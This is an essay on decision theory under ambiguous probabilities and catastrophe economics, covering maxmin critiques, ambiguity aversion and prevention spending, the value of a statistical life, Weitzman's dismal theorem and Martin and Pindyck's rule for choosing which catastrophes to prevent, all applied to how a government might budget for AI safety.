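Defenders of these theories often say it's reasonable to be cautious when information is poor. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) reply in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that this caution looks reasonable only when people choose once. If they choose, learn something and choose again, it can lead them to act absurdly.

Their examples use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose a player who follows the maxmin rule has a free ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow. For 10 cents, the player can swap it for a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is red or yellow. The free ticket might have only a one-third chance of winning, because there may be no yellow balls. The other ticket has exactly a two-thirds chance, so the player pays for the swap.

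The host then reveals whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the player may move the bet from red to black. Black now has at least a one-third chance, but there may be no red balls, so the player moves the bet. The player therefore wins on black or yellow, as with the free ticket, but is 10 cents poorer whichever ball comes up.

A player who foresaw this would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay not to be told. A government shouldn't want to behave like this, because much of AI safety research is meant to find out how dangerous AI systems are.

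The player could avoid the problem by sticking to the first plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the player's bet can then depend on money already spent. In their example, the player can pay to add a $10 prize for yellow before learning whether the ball is yellow. At a price of $3, the player buys the extra prize and, if the ball isn't yellow, bets on red. At a price above $3.33, the player declines and, if the ball isn't yellow, bets on black. Once yellow is ruled out, the only difference between the two situations is the $3 already spent, which should no longer matter.

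Other theorists have proposed changing how the player learns. In the same example, the player who paid $3 would respond to the news by ignoring every mix with fewer than 20 red balls, which makes red attractive enough for the player to keep the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a player who hadn't paid would still consider those mixes after hearing the same news. The player's beliefs would then depend on an earlier purchase instead of the evidence.

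They think people avoid the urn with unknown contents because they misapply a sensible habit. Outside a laboratory, somebody who offers a bet may have arranged the odds in their own favour. This could matter for AI, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to give a low estimate of its danger. A government should then revise its own estimate upwards, but it can do that without being averse to ambiguity.

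In reply, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler question whether relying on a single probability is rational either (*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, 2009). They imagine a health official who must decide whether to give babies a vaccine that prevents some deaths but may cause others, with no good estimate of either number. The official could pick a probability arbitrarily and follow it consistently, but would struggle to defend that choice to bereaved parents. Similarly, a government shouldn't go to war based on an assumed 90% chance that another country is building nuclear weapons if it could equally well have assumed 20%.

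Gilboa and colleagues accept that the maxmin rule breaks a consistency principle that seems rational. But they argue that beliefs should also rest on evidence, and that people sometimes have to give up some consistency to avoid claiming knowledge they don't have. They suggest either considering the worst case or keeping to a default, such as peace, until there is a good reason to abandon it.

The vaccine example also shows that considering the worst case can give little guidance. Babies might die because of the vaccine or because they didn't receive it, so neither choice is obviously the cautious one. The same problem arises in AI policy when a safety rule might also delay a useful medicine.

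Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but thinks people can reasonably look for *robust* choices, which turn out acceptably under many different probabilities. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Gilboa and Schmeidler drew attention to a real weakness of the standard approach, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

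A government therefore has good reason to distrust a single forecast, but much less reason to add a fixed percentage to its budget. It revises its plans every year as evidence arrives, so the problems with repeated choices apply to it. When information is poor, it can use a break-even calculation, like the one for vaccine factories, and may not have to choose between 0.1% and 10%.

### How ambiguity aversion can reduce prevention

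Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, tends to raise spending on insurance and preparedness but can lower spending on prevention.

Suppose a programme would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points whichever estimate is right, either from 0.1% to zero or from 10% to 9.9%. The household with $50,000 would pay about $33.00 for this if it averaged the estimates, and about $31.50 if it relied on the higher one. It would pay less in the second case because it would think it more likely that it will end up poor and miss the money it spent on prevention.

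The difference is small, and a different kind of programme reverses it. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk would cut 0.1% to 0.09% or 10% to 9%, so it would reduce the risk most in the scenario that worries the household most. The household would pay about $167 if it averaged the estimates and about $317 if it relied on the higher one. Alary and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by the economist Arthur Snow that proves a similar result for programmes that reduce every possible probability by the same proportion.

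Ambiguity aversion reduces prevention much more when people don't know whether the spending works. Suppose everybody agrees that the risk is 5%, and a research programme will either halve it or achieve nothing. The two outcomes seem equally likely, but nobody is confident of that. On average the programme lowers the risk to 3.75%. The household would pay:

- $416 under expected utility
- $397 under the smooth model with *a* = 10
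- $327 under the smooth model with *a* = 50
- nothing under maxmin.

The programme creates the ambiguity, because the household faces a known 5% risk without it and a risk that could be 2.5% or 5% with it. A household that assumes the worst therefore expects to pay for the programme and get no reduction in risk. A government that adopted maxmin because it feared AI could end up cancelling its own safety research, since research almost always has some chance of failing.

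*Do You Trust Your Insurer?* finds that when customers don't know how likely an insurer is to honour its contracts, those who are more averse to ambiguity buy less cover. The German participants in the coin experiment reacted similarly, but to a known chance of default.

*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises prevention when people pay before the uncertainty is resolved. Most AI safety spending comes well before the danger, so the small fall from $33.00 to $31.50 may not apply to it. But paying early doesn't raise prevention among people who doubt that the spending will work, and for AI safety that doubt is at least as large as doubt about the risk itself.

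### Does ambiguity raise the value of a life?

The household in these examples loses money but survives. When the danger is death, ambiguity aversion can raise willingness to pay for a different reason, though usually only slightly. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, shows that ambiguity aversion raises the VSL if people value an extra dollar more when alive than when dead.

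Ambiguity aversion makes people willing to pay more for safety because of the "dead anyway" effect. People who think they may well die soon have less reason to keep their money, so they will pay more for a small improvement in their chances of survival. An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the risk of death were higher, and so will also pay more.

If money is worth nothing to somebody after death, their VSL is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of death they already face. If ambiguity aversion nearly doubles the risk they act on, from 5.05% to 10%, their VSL rises by only 5.5%, from $10 million to about $10.6 million.

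Treich's own numerical example leads to a similar conclusion, that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium environmental policies often seem to include for uncertain risks. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), suggests that ambiguity aversion should usually have a modest effect on cost-benefit analysis.

More ambiguity doesn't necessarily raise the VSL, even when people are averse to ambiguity, as Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey show in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity*. Expert disagreement about AI therefore gives a government that already uses a VSL of $10 million little reason to raise it.

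### When willingness to pay has no limit

Uncertainty about probabilities can also support very large payments without any ambiguity aversion. The economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the *dismal theorem* in a 2009 paper on climate change. Scientists have limited data on how much the planet could warm, so they can't rule out extreme outcomes. Weitzman showed that if probability falls too slowly as outcomes get worse, and people become desperate enough as consumption approaches zero, society should be willing to give up any share of what it has to remove the danger.

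A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a *fat tail*. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses a formula for the size of a disaster that shows how sensitive the result is. If a disaster happens, the chance that less than a share *z* of consumption remains is *z*^β, so a smaller β means a fatter tail.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a disaster, and people's risk aversion γ is 4, the value Barro preferred. The share *w* of consumption they would give up to remove the danger satisfies

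(1 − *w*)⁻³ = 0.99 + 0.01 × β ÷ (β − 3).

| β | Average loss in a disaster | Chance that a disaster destroys over 90% of consumption | Share people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 3.1 | 24.4% | 1 in 1,260 | 8% |
| 3.01 | 24.9% | 1 in 1,020 | 37% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 1 in 1,000 | Everything |

The first and last disasters do similar damage on average, yet people would pay 1% of their consumption to remove the first and everything they have to remove the last. The difference comes from outcomes in which almost nothing is left, and nobody has data on how likely those are. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming β is greater than γ − 1, which rules out tails this fat.

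William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied to Weitzman that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that this condition makes little sense. If the value of an extra unit has any limit, willingness to pay is finite, however fat the tail. He also showed that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

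The table's last row shows the effect of limiting how far people's utility can fall. If the limit is their utility at 1% of normal consumption, they would give up 4.2% of their consumption instead of everything. If it is their utility at 0.1% of normal consumption, they would give up 6.1%.

These replies remove the infinite answer but don't show that a small budget is enough. A government still has to decide how bad it would be if almost nobody survived, and extinction isn't the same as very low consumption. Jones's model avoids Weitzman's problem by putting a finite value on each life, but its answer then depends on that value.

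### Why the values of preventing several catastrophes don't add up

Taken literally, the dismal theorem could also require society to give up everything to prevent each of several disasters, which is impossible. Martin and Pindyck show that a similar problem arises even when the amount worth paying to prevent each disaster is finite. A government can't separately work out what it should pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, a pandemic and a nuclear attack, and then spend the total.

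In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would leave a quarter. Society can give up a share of its consumption now and at that later date to prevent them. With a γ of 2:

- If only one of the disasters existed, society would give up 33% to prevent it.
- If both exist, it would give up 40% to prevent one of them.
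- It would give up 60% to prevent both, not 80%.

The first increase, from 33% to 40%, occurs because the second disaster would leave people poorer, which makes further losses hurt more. Other unsolved dangers therefore raise the value of AI safety. But paying to prevent one disaster also leaves society with less, so each further sacrifice hurts more.

Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35%. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since society would give up 40% to prevent either disaster alone. But after preventing one, it would give up only 33% of what it has left to prevent the second, so it should prevent only one, even though the two are identical.

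For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert costs and benefits into utility. If *w* is the share of consumption society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ is the share that preventing it would really cost, then

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−γ) − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

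In their words, "benefits add, costs multiply". The rule can give surprising answers. In one example, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of consumption. Preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. With a γ of 2, *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5 for the first, and *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each of the others.

| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Score |
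|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.563 | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one of the three catastrophes, it should choose the first. If it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the other two and not the first. A government that dealt with the biggest problem first and then looked at the rest would miss this plan.

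Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they describe as very rough. With a γ of 2, society would give up 16% of consumption to remove the risk of a "mega-virus", 9% for nuclear terrorism and 5% for bioterrorism. The seven amounts add up to 46%, but society would give up only 34% to remove all seven risks. It should prevent five of them and leave out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a γ of 4, it should no longer prevent bioterrorism and storms. It should now prevent a climate catastrophe, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very severe losses.

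AI isn't one of the seven catastrophes, but suppose society would give up 10% of consumption to remove the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that doing so would cost 8%. With a γ of 2, *B* is 0.111 and *K* is 0.087, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.28. Preventing another catastrophe is worthwhile only if this ratio exceeds 1 plus the sum of the *B*s for those that society already prevents. On Martin and Pindyck's figures, after allowing for the way AI would raise the value of removing the other dangers, that threshold is about 1.21 if society prevents only the mega-virus, so the AI programme would be worthwhile. If society prevents all five, the threshold is about 1.50 and the programme would not be worthwhile.

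This interaction matters only when the total cost is large. Philanthropists' current spending on AI safety is far too small to make people noticeably poorer, so governments can judge programmes of that size separately. They can't separately judge the budgets of 8% or 16% of GDP that Jones's model sometimes supports, especially if another model supports similar sums for pandemics.

The rule also works for programmes that reduce a risk without eliminating it. Removing half of the risk gives half of *B*, but is worth more than half of *w*. When γ is 2, a society that would give up 40% of consumption to remove a risk completely would give up 25% to remove half of it. The first reductions in a very large risk are worth the most because society hasn't yet given up much consumption.

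Martin and Pindyck's main calculations assume that each catastrophe can happen repeatedly, so they don't cover extinction. They account for deaths by treating the loss of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as the loss of the same share of consumption.

Some programmes reduce more than one danger. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a policy against nuclear terrorism that also helps prevent bioterrorism, and they treat the two as one catastrophe with one cost. A government could treat vaccine factories the same way, since they help against both natural and engineered viruses. If separate offices budgeted for AI and pandemics, each might count only part of the benefit, and both could reject a programme that was worth its cost.
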